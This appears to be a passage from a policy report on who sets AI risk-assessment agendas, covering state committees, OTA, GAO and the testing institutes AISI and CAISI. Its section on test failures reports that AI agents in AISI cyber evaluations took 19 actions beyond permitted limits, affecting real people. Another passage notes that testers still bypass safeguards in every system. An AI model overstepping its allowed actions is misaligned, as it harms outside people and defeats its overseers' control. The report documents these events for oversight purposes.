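The incentives in the second premise are easy to understand. An official who asks about another department's risk may start a quarrel and get a report he cannot use. If the risk is ten years away, he pays for the study now and a successor benefits. Studying a risk that his own department may have helped create is even more awkward. For example, a health ministry that has spent three years urging hospitals to buy AI diagnostic tools has little reason to commission a study of whether doctors who rely on them are losing the ability to diagnose patients themselves.

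A more senior sponsor can solve the first of these problems. Nobody is responsible for a risk that crosses the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Treasury until somebody above all three takes charge of it, and Trump's task force has members from each. But an assessment for a senior sponsor is more likely to blame the sponsor's own policies, because the White House is responsible for far more policies than any one department. The task force's orders are that America must stay ahead in AI, and few sponsors would be willing to ask whether the race to stay ahead is itself making AI more dangerous.

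Yet sponsors do sometimes ask about extreme risks. In 2024 the company Gladstone AI completed a report that the US State Department had commissioned. Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans* recounts its warning that AI could lead to human extinction through weaponisation and loss of control. Claims Journal's *AI is Creating New Categories of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) says the report named an "acute competitive dynamic" among the leading AI companies as a key driver of the risk. The report still fits the rest of the argument quite well, because the spread of dangerous weapons is part of the State Department's business and the report put much of the blame on companies.

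The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is often left unstated. If one sponsor ignores a risk that another studies, that is just a sensible division of work.

### What 18 state committees covered

The best available comparison comes from the American states. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found 31 AI committees set up by state legislatures or governors, 18 of which had published a report. It recorded every risk that each report mentioned and compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 risks collected from 65 documents, mostly academic, and sorted into 24 categories.

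| Risk | Share of the research literature that mentions it | Share of state reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
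| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 50% |
| Failures of governance | 30% | 33% |
| AI that works less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |

None of the 18 reports mentioned AI systems that pursue their own goals. If each report had had a 48% chance of mentioning them, the chance of this result would be about one in 130,000.

That calculation is unfair to the committees because 48% is the wrong baseline. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that they compared reports of all kinds, some only five pages long, with literature that other researchers had selected because it catalogues AI risks. A short report about state government will naturally mention fewer risks. But brevity can't be the whole explanation, because then every row of the table should show a fall. The committees mentioned jobs and disinformation about as often as researchers did, and unequal performance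 nearly three times as often.

The pattern fits the idea that sponsors ask about risks they are responsible for managing. States run schools, employ police and enforce laws against discrimination, so a committee that finds a biased hiring tool can propose a remedy. A governor has few ways to stop a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes from a laboratory, and may reasonably assume that the federal government is dealing with both. The pattern also fits the claim that sponsors avoid distant risks, since most of the reports came out in 2023 and 2024, when a runaway AI agent was still largely hypothetical. Eighteen reports are too few to separate these two explanations.

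There is little sign that committees avoided embarrassing subjects. They mentioned governance failures slightly more often than the literature did, and some warned of covert surveillance in connection with government services. But a mention can be very brief. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how thoroughly each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in different sectors. For government services, benefits scored 30 out of a possible 36 and risks scored 21. For agriculture, the reports described benefits but no risks.

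The reasons for setting up the committees may partly explain this imbalance. Eleven of the 18 gave economic growth as an aim and ten wanted to improve government operations, although 15 also cited responsible governance. The choice of speakers probably contributed too. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, of whom 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

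The study can't show that having a sponsor caused any of these gaps, because it had no comparison group of similar reports that state officials wrote without one. How often a risk appears in the literature also doesn't measure the size of that risk. Funders and fashion influence researchers too, and a risk can appear in half of all papers because it is easy to write about. The table shows that the committees' agenda differs from the researchers', but the reader has to judge which is closer to the right one.

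### The new remits of 2025

In two cases, a sponsor changed a national testing institute's agenda while the institute stayed in place.

When the UK government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing.

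In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI). Its new remit was to evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors and other hidden weaknesses in AI systems from rival countries.

That February, a UK minister decided that an institute should not work on bias, though bias had not become a smaller problem. One sentence in an announcement was enough to make the change. This is strong evidence that sponsors control the agenda, but weaker evidence that they skew it. Someone who chose risks strictly by size might have made the same decision, because an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people and a biased hiring tool could not.

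The word "demonstrable" in the American remit further supports the argument. A risk that nobody has demonstrated may be small, or researchers may not have found a way to test for it. In the second case, uncertainty is a reason to study the risk, but a remit that requires a demonstration first will tend to leave it out. Whether the institute studies such risks depends largely on how strictly its managers interpret the word.

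National sponsors told their institutes to concentrate on almost exactly the risks that state committees neglected, and the UK institute's sponsor told it not to study the risk those committees stressed most. Sponsors at each level seem to ask about what they are responsible for. Together they cover more risks than any one of them does, which weakens the fourth premise of the argument for skew.

Neither kind of sponsor is responsible for some risks. The gradual loss of human agency is probably one, since only one state report in 18 mentioned it and it is not obviously a security matter. The concentration of power in a few AI companies may be another. International work may help here. The 2026 International AI Safety Report discusses human autonomy and the labour market, but no particular official is waiting to act on it. Cybersecurity, by contrast, has attracted the attention of GAO, AISI,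 CAISI and now PCAST.

### Skewed topics and skewed findings

A sponsor can skew a research agenda even when every finding is accurate. An honest report on cyberattacks, for example, does not inform a government about unemployment. People who distrust sponsored research often worry instead about a different problem, that the sponsor will pay for the findings it wants.

Research has linked company funding to both the choice of research questions and the results. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies and found that companies tend to favour questions about products and activities they can sell. Internal documents from several industries also showed that companies funded topics that supported their legal and political positions. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for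 the medical research network Cochrane, found that company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies.

Standard checks of study quality did not explain that difference. One possible reason is that a company can choose the comparison, for example by testing its drug against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the existing treatment. The result is then correct but doesn't answer the doctors' question. A sponsor can do the same through the terms of reference for an AI assessment. If the sponsor asks whether a new model is more dangerous than the models already on sale, the answer may be a reassuring "no" even if all of them are dangerous.

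In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) studied how American biomedical scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics. He found that it took a substantial amount of money to move scientists even slightly away from their existing work. A government sponsor has an easier task, though, because it can appoint people who already work on the topic it prefers.

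A government can also influence which risks are studied by changing a research institution's place in government instead of its grants. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency replaced its formerly independent research office with a unit inside the agency head's office. An official has since said that the administration's priorities sway the research (Graham, 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). That remark alone does not show that anyone has distorted a finding, because priorities can affect which topics are studied without changing the results.

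Independent reviewers can check a finding by repeating the tests or examining the data, which is easier when the methods are published. These checks don't reveal which risks were left out of the assessment. For that, readers need a list of the risks the sponsor considered and rejected, with reasons, and sponsors seldom publish one.

The task force's choice of the three areas could skew which topics PCAST studies, and the members' business interests could skew the findings. It is hard to predict in which direction those interests would skew them, because an executive might play down the dangers of AI to avoid regulation, or stress them in the hope of rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

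### Whether a narrower agenda can do more good

The main reply to the charge that sponsors skew the agenda is that a study does no good if nobody uses it, however well its topic was chosen. Officials are more likely to use work they asked for, on a subject they control, when they have a decision to make. A sponsor who picks four convenient risks might therefore achieve more than an independent panel that covers everything.

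The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Weiss's conditions for problem-solving use include a defined decision and people with the authority to make it, and a sponsor is better placed than an outsider to supply both. American cities were much more likely to adopt changes to mailings they already sent, which suggests that an office is more likely to use findings when it has a routine for doing so. Migineishvili and colleagues cite research in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, but states that already wanted such laws may have been more likely to set up committees. In Landry's survey of Canadian researchers, focusing a project on users' needs made no detectable difference to whether anyone used it.

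Suppose the reply is right and there are ten risks. A sponsor commissions studies of four that suit it, and each study has a 40% chance of leading to a useful decision. An independent panel would instead study all ten, with a 10% chance for each. These percentages are invented, and the example assumes that a useful decision prevents the same fraction of the harm whichever risk it concerns.

If all ten risks are equally severe, the sponsor's plan leads to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 useful decisions on average, and the panel's plan leads to 10 × 0.1 = 1. The sponsor's plan does better even though it leaves six risks unstudied. It loses this advantage only if the chance that each of its studies is used falls from 40% to 25%.

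Now suppose one risk is 20 times as severe as each of the others, and we weight each decision by the severity of the risk it addresses.

| Severity of the risks | Sponsor studies four | Panel studies all ten |
|---|---|---|
| All ten have severity 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| One risk has severity 20, and the sponsor leaves it out | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| One risk has severity 20, and the sponsor includes it | 9.2 | 2.9 |

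If the sponsor leaves out the severe risk, the two plans break even when that risk is seven times as severe as each of the others. The panel does better above that point, so the severe risk does not have to be 20 times worse.

More generally, the panel does better when the sponsor's four risks account for less than a quarter of the total severity. Four risks chosen at random would account for 40% on average. So in this example, agenda skew outweighs the benefits of sponsorship only if sponsors choose risks that are considerably less severe than a random selection. The evidence from the states and the national institutes shows that sponsors choose risks by responsibility, but it doesn't establish whether this leads them toward severe risks or away from them.

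The 40% figure may also overstate the effect of the sponsor's studies, because an official who commissions a study of a risk he already plans to tackle might have made the same decision without it. If more than 15 of those 40 percentage points are decisions that would have happened anyway, and the panel's studies caused all of its 10%, the panel does better even when the risks are equally severe.

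A sponsor could also choose three of the four topics and let the assessor choose the last one. If the assessor picks the risk with severity 20, and that study has the panel's 10% chance of being used, the total is 3 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.1 = 3.2. This is higher than both the sponsor's 1.6 and the panel's 2.9. If all ten risks are equally severe, the same arrangement lowers the sponsor's total slightly, from 1.6 to 1.3.

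In this example, assessors need to be only slightly better than chance at identifying the severe risk. Letting them choose is worthwhile if they have at least a 16% chance of finding it among the seven risks that the sponsor left, and a blind guess would succeed 14% of the time.

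## How technology assessment offices choose their topics

Some legislatures already let assessors pick some or all of their topics. Since the 1970s, legislatures in America and Europe have set up technology assessment offices with very different rules about who may propose a study and who approves it.

| Office | Who proposes topics | Who approves them |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment (1972–1995) | Committee chairs, the office's board, its director | A board of six Democrats and six Republicans |
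| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress, its leaders and members, the head of GAO | GAO, following an order of priority agreed with Congress |
| Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag | Committees and parliamentary groups | The Bundestag's research committee |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | Mostly its own staff | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts |
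| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | Its staff, after consulting parliament and others | Its own board |

### How a study began at the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because members felt outmatched by the executive branch. Federal agencies proposed most new technology programmes, and the scientists who testified about a programme were often the ones who would spend its funding. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts about 750 publications over the office's life, including assessments and background papers.

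A study usually started with a conversation between OTA and a committee's staff, but it also needed a formal request. Under the U.S. Code, that request can come from a committee chair, the office's governing board, or the director in consultation with the board. A committee's senior minority member had to make the request through the chair, who belonged to the majority party.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)'s account, its staff checked whether they had the resources, whether they could provide useful information, and whether interest in the topic was broad and bipartisan. The director then sent a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, which decided whether to go ahead. Six senators and six representatives voted on the board, with half the votes held by each party, so neither party could approve a study alone. This kept OTA from working for just one party, but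 also made it hard to study a risk that only one party took seriously.

For a major study, OTA recruited an advisory panel of outside experts and people from affected groups, such as companies, unions and environmental organisations. Panel members criticised the plan and the drafts. Unlike members of the commissions Weiss described, they did not have to agree with each other or endorse the report, and OTA took responsibility for its contents. Fred Wood, a former OTA staff member, called the participation of organised groups a "bedrock" principle but admitted that it took time and still left some people unsatisfied. The board reviewed each major study before OTA released it.

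### Why the reports gave options

OTA's reports set out several possible policies, with arguments for and against each, and did not recommend one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, defended this approach in 2006. He argued that members of Congress often don't want to be told what to do, and instead want a trustworthy account of the choices so they can decide for themselves.

Assessment offices also have a principled reason to give options rather than recommendations. Experts can estimate how many accidents a safety rule would prevent and how much it would cost, but whether the rule is worth the money depends on values, and voters elect politicians to make that judgment. An office with a board split evenly between two parties had a practical reason too, because a recommendation would often have given one party something to use against the other.

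Assessors still use their own judgement when they present options rather than recommendations. In a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Richard Sclove argued that OTA contributed to a misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective, when in fact framing a study involves value judgements. For example, an assessor who lists four ways to regulate AI models but omits a ban has made a ban less likely, even though the report recommends nothing.

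### Neutrality as a survival strategy

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bimber uses OTA's history to argue that how experts behave depends on the structure of the institution they serve. This challenges the common view that experts who work close to politicians end up taking sides. An adviser to one president benefits from being useful to that president and can risk annoying the other party. OTA worked for dozens of committees in two chambers, and both parties sat on its board. Any of these politicians could attack its budget, and the minority party might control that budget in two years. OTA's safest strategy was to give nobody a reason to treat it as an enemy. On this account, OTA was neutral because of its situation, not because its staff were unusually impartial.

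OTA's early history fits this account. Its second director, Russell Peterson, wanted it to set more of its own agenda and asked outsiders to suggest topics. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) recounts that Congress disliked this direction and that his tenure was short. His successor, John Gibbons, focused on serving Congress and staying out of controversy. By 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible, largely because it avoided firm stands on policy.

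Neutrality did not protect OTA when its findings were controversial. In the 1980s its staff doubted that President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, would work as promised. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of OTA of putting the political goal of discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis. Gibbons had three analysts review the disputed study, and they advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, later said that OTA had simply reported that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. If he was right, the finding would have helped the programme's opponents however carefully OTA worded it.

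OTA's choice of topics also drew complaints, even though its board was split evenly between the parties. The reporter Donald Lambro wrote in 1980 that many of OTA's studies concentrated on issues of special concern to Senator Edward Kennedy.

### Too slow, and hard to defend

OTA's reports generally took 18 months or longer. Each Congress lasts 24 months, so a committee that requested a study at the end of its third month would receive it, at best, a few weeks before the next election. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that reports too often came well after members had decided. OTA's staff tried to make up for this by testifying, giving briefings and writing shorter papers, but the full assessments remained slow because they needed panels, contractors and outside review.

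OTA also could not easily show what its reports achieved, because they made no recommendations that it could count as accepted. As early as 1979, Senator Jim Sasser, who oversaw OTA's budget, passed on colleagues' complaints that most of the studies "end up in the warehouse gathering dust".

Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while OTA was under threat, quotes Senate Republicans' argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. OTA cost about $22 million a year and had about 190 staff. Representative Amo Houghton proposed continuing its work within the research service for $15 million, but Congress did not adopt his plan and ended OTA's funding in 1995.

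The closure has two main explanations. Washington Monthly attributes it to a political grudge, which fits the quarrel over missile defence. Bimber emphasises that OTA had a less formal role in making policy than its sister agencies. No bill had to wait for an OTA report, whereas the Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates the cost of bills, so members would notice within weeks if it closed.

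The House debate gives Bimber's explanation some support. Ron Packard, who led the case for the cut, praised the office's "good, solid professionals" and said other agencies could do the same work. His praise might have hidden a grudge, but if he meant it, OTA still had its reputation for neutrality, and that reputation did not save it. Because the office was neutral, it had little reason to fear attack, but it also had few allies who would lose much if it closed.

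Some evidence suggests that Congress lost access to expertise when the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed in 1995. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Mclaren's summary of that work, *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, reports that committees that had relied on OTA have since been unable to bring in the same level of experts from research organisations. Other changes in Congress after 1995 may explain part of this, but OTA may also have helped committees find experts. Counting the OTA options that became law would not reveal that effect.

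### What the Government Accountability Office does now

GAO took over technology assessment gradually. In 2002 it ran a pilot study on fingerprint scanners and similar technologies for border control, after three senators suggested the subject. Two years later a Senate committee told GAO to take on further assessments only if the leaders of both chambers supported them, which gave more people a veto than OTA's rule had. This restriction helps explain why GAO published just 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020, though small budgets were probably also a reason. After Congress encouraged it to expand, GAO created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019.

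Most of GAO's topics still come from Congress. Government Executive (2025) reports that 95% of GAO's work, which includes ordinary audits, responds to a law or a congressional request, and that the office receives more than 600 such mandates and requests a year. GAO's protocols, which it drew up in consultation with Congress, put legal mandates first, then requests from congressional and committee leaders, then those from individual members. Requests from a committee's senior minority member rank equally with the chair's. This fixes a weakness in OTA's rule, under which the minority needed the chair to pass on its request.

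The sponsor also influences the scope. Before GAO studied machine learning in drug development, for example, its staff discussed the focus and central questions with the members of Congress who had requested the work, according to *The Return of Science and Technology Assessment for Congress* in Issues in Science and Technology. Requesters can also usually delay a GAO report's public release for up to 30 days, which is long enough to time it for a hearing but too short to suppress it.

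GAO's November 2026 assessment of AI and cybersecurity examines how AI has helped attackers, how defenders use it, what difficulties they face, and which policies might help. Its cover names no sponsor, and the report is addressed to "congressional addressees", which doesn't show whether a committee requested the study, a law required it or GAO chose the subject. Nextgov reports that Representative August Pfluger has called in a letter for a GAO review of how attackers use AI. That subject overlaps with the assessment, but the overlap doesn't show that his letter prompted it.

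For its assessment, GAO interviewed officials, academics and companies and held a multi-day meeting of experts. The assessment offers 16 policy options under four goals: better security guidance, more research, control of AI tools throughout their use, and a stronger workforce. One option is to require human authorisation before AI takes consequential security actions. Another is to keep a simpler backup system in case an AI tool fails.

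None of the 16 policy options is a recommendation. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) explains that policy options do not endorse a course of action and are for policymakers in general, who may include legislators, agencies, companies and standards bodies. In its ordinary audits, by contrast, GAO often tells a named agency what to do, and it tracks whether agencies follow its advice. The policy options it gives Congress are not directed at a particular agency, so no agency has to explain why it ignored them.

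### Three European offices

The Dutch Rathenau Institute has the most freedom of the offices in the table. The education and science ministry funds it, but the institute's board sets its work programme after consulting parliament, officials and others. It can address the public as well as politicians, and it often makes recommendations. It also accepts requests. In 2014, the Dutch Senate called for work on the ethics of digital technology, and the institute published its report in 2017.

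Germany's office is much closer to OTA. Scientists at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology run it under contract, but parliamentary committees and groups propose the main studies and the Bundestag's research committee approves them. The researchers have scientific independence once a study begins. The office also scans for new developments, which lets them suggest topics that no politician has raised.

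The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology falls between the two. Its staff suggest most topics, and a board of MPs, peers and outside experts decides which to pursue. Its best-known publications are four-page briefings without recommendations. A short briefing takes little work, so the board can approve an unfamiliar topic without giving up a large study. However, four pages leave little room for new evidence, and the office mostly summarises others' research.

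### Whether freer choice widens coverage or lowers use

An office with more freedom will probably cover more of the risks that sponsors neglect, but the evidence here is a single example. In 2014 the Rathenau Institute published a report on "intimate technology", meaning devices that people wear or have implanted, or that track and influence their behaviour. That subject is close to the loss of human agency, which only one of the 18 American state committees mentioned. A proper test would compare the topics that several offices chose over many years, allowing for differences in budget and national politics.

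It is also uncertain whether assessments are used less when offices choose their own topics. Peterson's short time at OTA suggests that legislators resent an office with its own agenda. The Heritage Foundation likewise thought concerns about bias were most serious for OTA work that the board had not requested or reviewed. But the Rathenau Institute and its predecessor have lasted since 1986. The Danish Board of Technology, which also chose many of its own projects, lost its state funding in 2012. OTA lost its funding too, despite its close ties to the legislature, so these cases don't show that either rule works better.

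Legislators don't always use the studies they request. OTA's board controlled its programme, yet senators complained that its studies went unread. After OTA closed, Congress briefly turned to the National Academies, a private organisation of leading scientists that produces reports under contract. The number of reports Congress requested or mandated rose from about 22 to 59 in 1997–98, then returned to its earlier level by 2001–02. The Congressional Research Service suggests that members may have needed less advice, run short of money or found the reports unhelpful.

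An office's freedom to choose its own topics probably has less effect on whether policymakers use its studies than it first appears, because the office can choose a topic itself and still find a committee that wants the answer. The likely problem is a study that nobody in power wants when it begins or when it ends. An assessor can reduce that risk by looking for an interested committee early, though a committee that joins late may also try to narrow the questions.

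### Mixed rules and their costs

One compromise is to reserve part of the budget for topics that the assessor chooses. GAO already keeps a "limited portion" of its resources for work that its head initiates, with an emphasis on long-term issues that cut across agencies. If the 5% of its work that Congress did not request or require used 5% of its $811.9 million budget for 2024, that work cost about $41 million. For comparison, OTA's largest annual budget was $35.1 million in 2019 dollars. But GAO's reserve has to cover every subject from defence to health care, so AI may get very little of it.

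The main drawback of a reserve for independent studies is that it displaces studies committees would have sponsored. If an office like OTA reserved a fifth of its final full-year budget of $33.4 million (in 2019 dollars), it would have $6.7 million, enough for about seven publications a year at OTA's average output, counting short papers as well as full assessments. Unless Congress increased the total budget, committees would get about seven fewer sponsored publications a year. In the earlier hypothetical example, officials use 40% of sponsored studies and 10% of independent ones, so an independent study would have to address a risk at least four times as severe to justify replacing a sponsored one.

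Congress could pay for extra studies instead. For fiscal 2005, GAO asked for $545,000 to hire four people and pay contractors, enough for one technology assessment a year. Even if the price has tripled since then, one independent AI assessment a year would cost about $1.6 million. Finding that money would be easier than protecting it after a study embarrassed a member of the committee that provides it.

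A cheaper design is to have the assessor propose topics and let legislators choose, as the UK office does. The cost is mostly staff time spent on proposals that legislators don't take up. This design ensures that legislators at least hear about a neglected risk, though they can still reject the topic because it is awkward. An office could support its proposals with a horizon scan, a report of perhaps 20 to 60 pages on developments that might matter later. A scan can identify a risk that deserves attention but can't measure it well.

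Congress could also let any member, or a set number of members, start a study at a revived OTA, an option the Congressional Research Service lists. A group of 40 members from either party could then get a study of AI and human agency without persuading a committee chair. The office would receive more requests than it could handle, including some meant mainly to embarrass opponents, so somebody would still have to set priorities.

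The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Reform the Government Accountability Office for the Twenty-First Century* proposes giving GAO's head more power to decline requests and having Congress require fewer low-impact studies. This would free staff without a larger budget. But the foundation also wants GAO to favour work with the highest expected financial returns or improvements in management. That standard suits an audit of wasteful spending much better than a study of a rare AI disaster, so the proposal could worsen agenda skew.

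In *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO During Its Leadership Transition*, the same foundation calls for more openness about which requests GAO prioritises and why. Publishing that information would take some staff time and annoy a few members of Congress, but it would have few other drawbacks. Outsiders could then see which AI risks legislators had asked about and GAO had put off, though they would still need a horizon scan to find risks that nobody had asked about.

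## How AI testing institutes get access and report findings

Technology assessment offices work mostly from interviews, expert meetings and published research, but a testing institute needs access to the AI model itself, preferably before its public release. It normally has to get that access from the company that built the model.

A finding can pass through five steps on its way to a decision. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur break into a water company's computers. The developer gives the institute's staff access to the model, and they run tests and find that it could. They tell the developer privately so that the developer can strengthen the safeguards before release. They also brief officials or ministers, who might shorten the deadline for water companies to fix software flaws. The institute may then publish what it found, leaving out details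 that would help an attacker.

The US road safety agency controls most of the process that turns car safety tests into rules. It crashes cars into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Governments that test AI have much less control. A developer can withhold a model or ignore a finding, and the officials who hear about a finding may have no rule they can change in response.

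### Who can refuse access

AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. Only legislation could change that, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). AISI's parent department, DSIT (2026), reported in July that the institute had nonetheless tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. The American centre, CAISI, also depends on agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026).

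Companies that cooperate get expert testing and good relations with a government, and a voluntary scheme that works may reduce the pressure for a compulsory one. But in September 2026 AISI lost access because of a third party.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until US agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. An unnamed senior administration official said that the developers were American and that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. This reasoning has some merit, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't repaired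 them yet, but that also gives Britain a reason to want the model early.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for at least one model. By 9 September, more than a month before the reversal, Anthropic had left AISI out of the pre-release tests of its Mythos 5.1 model, the first time it had done so, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026).

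If a developer plans to give an institute three weeks with a model before release, a 17-day delay leaves the testers only four days unless the developer postpones the release. They can still test the model after release and tell ministers what they find, but by then attackers can use it too.

The White House made a request, not an order. However, in June the administration had forced Anthropic to disable its newest models, and by July it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). A company with that experience would probably not treat a White House request as optional.

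Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test any model before a company offers it in the UK. This would help if a developer lost interest in cooperating. It would help less in a dispute like the one in September, because the developer could satisfy both governments by releasing the model in America first and in Britain later. AISI would then test the model only after it was already in use elsewhere.

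### Money, directors and a test that went wrong

CAISSI, whose full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the budget of its UK counterpart, AISI, which implies that AISI receives roughly $80 million. If an experienced engineer costs $400,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 25 engineers and leave nothing for computing power. AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

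The budget of the American centre, CAISI, has stayed the same for three fiscal years while the models have become far more capable, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in July that the centre needed resources to attract people who could easily earn more in the private sector. A bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, who helped lead the House's AI task force, would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre would need.

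CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna (2026), a letter to the Commerce Secretary from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, calls Fall's departure a resignation but cites public reports that the White House forced him out. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, then became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

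AISI has changed directors too. Adam Beaumont had been director for only a few months when he wrote *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), and by September 2026 Henry de Zoete held the job. But CAISI went months with only a part-time leader. This probably matters most for access and briefings, because an institute needs somebody senior enough to negotiate with a company's leadership and to press unwelcome findings on officials.

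A larger budget doesn't prevent mistakes in the tests. In late July 2026, during cyber tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took action against real people outside the tests. AISI reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 actions beyond the permitted limits, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most of them in one long sequence by a single agent. The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

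The AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened controls on internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It resumed most of the work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Tests with less access are safer but may underestimate what a model can do.

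The pause overlapped with the White House request. For about a week in late September, AISI was not running its most dangerous cyber tests and could not count on getting new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What developers do with the findings

Reporting a finding to the developer is the most direct way to get a change made, because the developer controls the safeguards and can alter them without a new law. It also makes sense to keep the report private until the developer has fixed the problem, since attackers could use a published method for getting past a safeguard.

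AISI has reported many such weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, refers to "a large number" of vulnerabilities, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri refer to dozens. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says AISI helped companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used.

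The number of vulnerabilities AISI found is a poor measure of what it achieved, for the same reasons that the number of accepted recommendations is a poor measure of what GAO achieved. One vulnerability might be a trick that works once in a hundred attempts, while another might let anyone get instructions for making a weapon. Large developers also have their own security teams, which might have found some of the same flaws a week later.

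According to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025), AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that safeguards had improved overall, although testers could still get past them in every system and protection varied between companies. AISI's private reports may have contributed to the improvement. But a developer can fix each weakness it hears about and still release a vulnerable model, because testers or attackers find others.

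The institute also can't require a developer to fix a problem, and if it publicly criticises a company for ignoring a finding, the company may be slower to share its next model. An institute that relies on voluntary access therefore has a reason to be gentle with the companies it tests. Outsiders can't easily check whether AISI has been gentle, because its reports to developers are private.

### Why CAISSI stopped publishing

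On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models. The reason given was that the government was still implementing a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

President Trump had signed the order a week earlier. According to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Secrecy can therefore limit private reports as well as public ones, and a company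 might not hear about a weakness that only it can fix.

Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed public ranking of models by hacking ability would help criminals choose which one to use. But the order covers cyber capability, while CAISSI also studied other subjects, and an institute can often publish a result without the method. The pause may have been meant to last only until agencies had sorted out the new process, but it has lasted a long time. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

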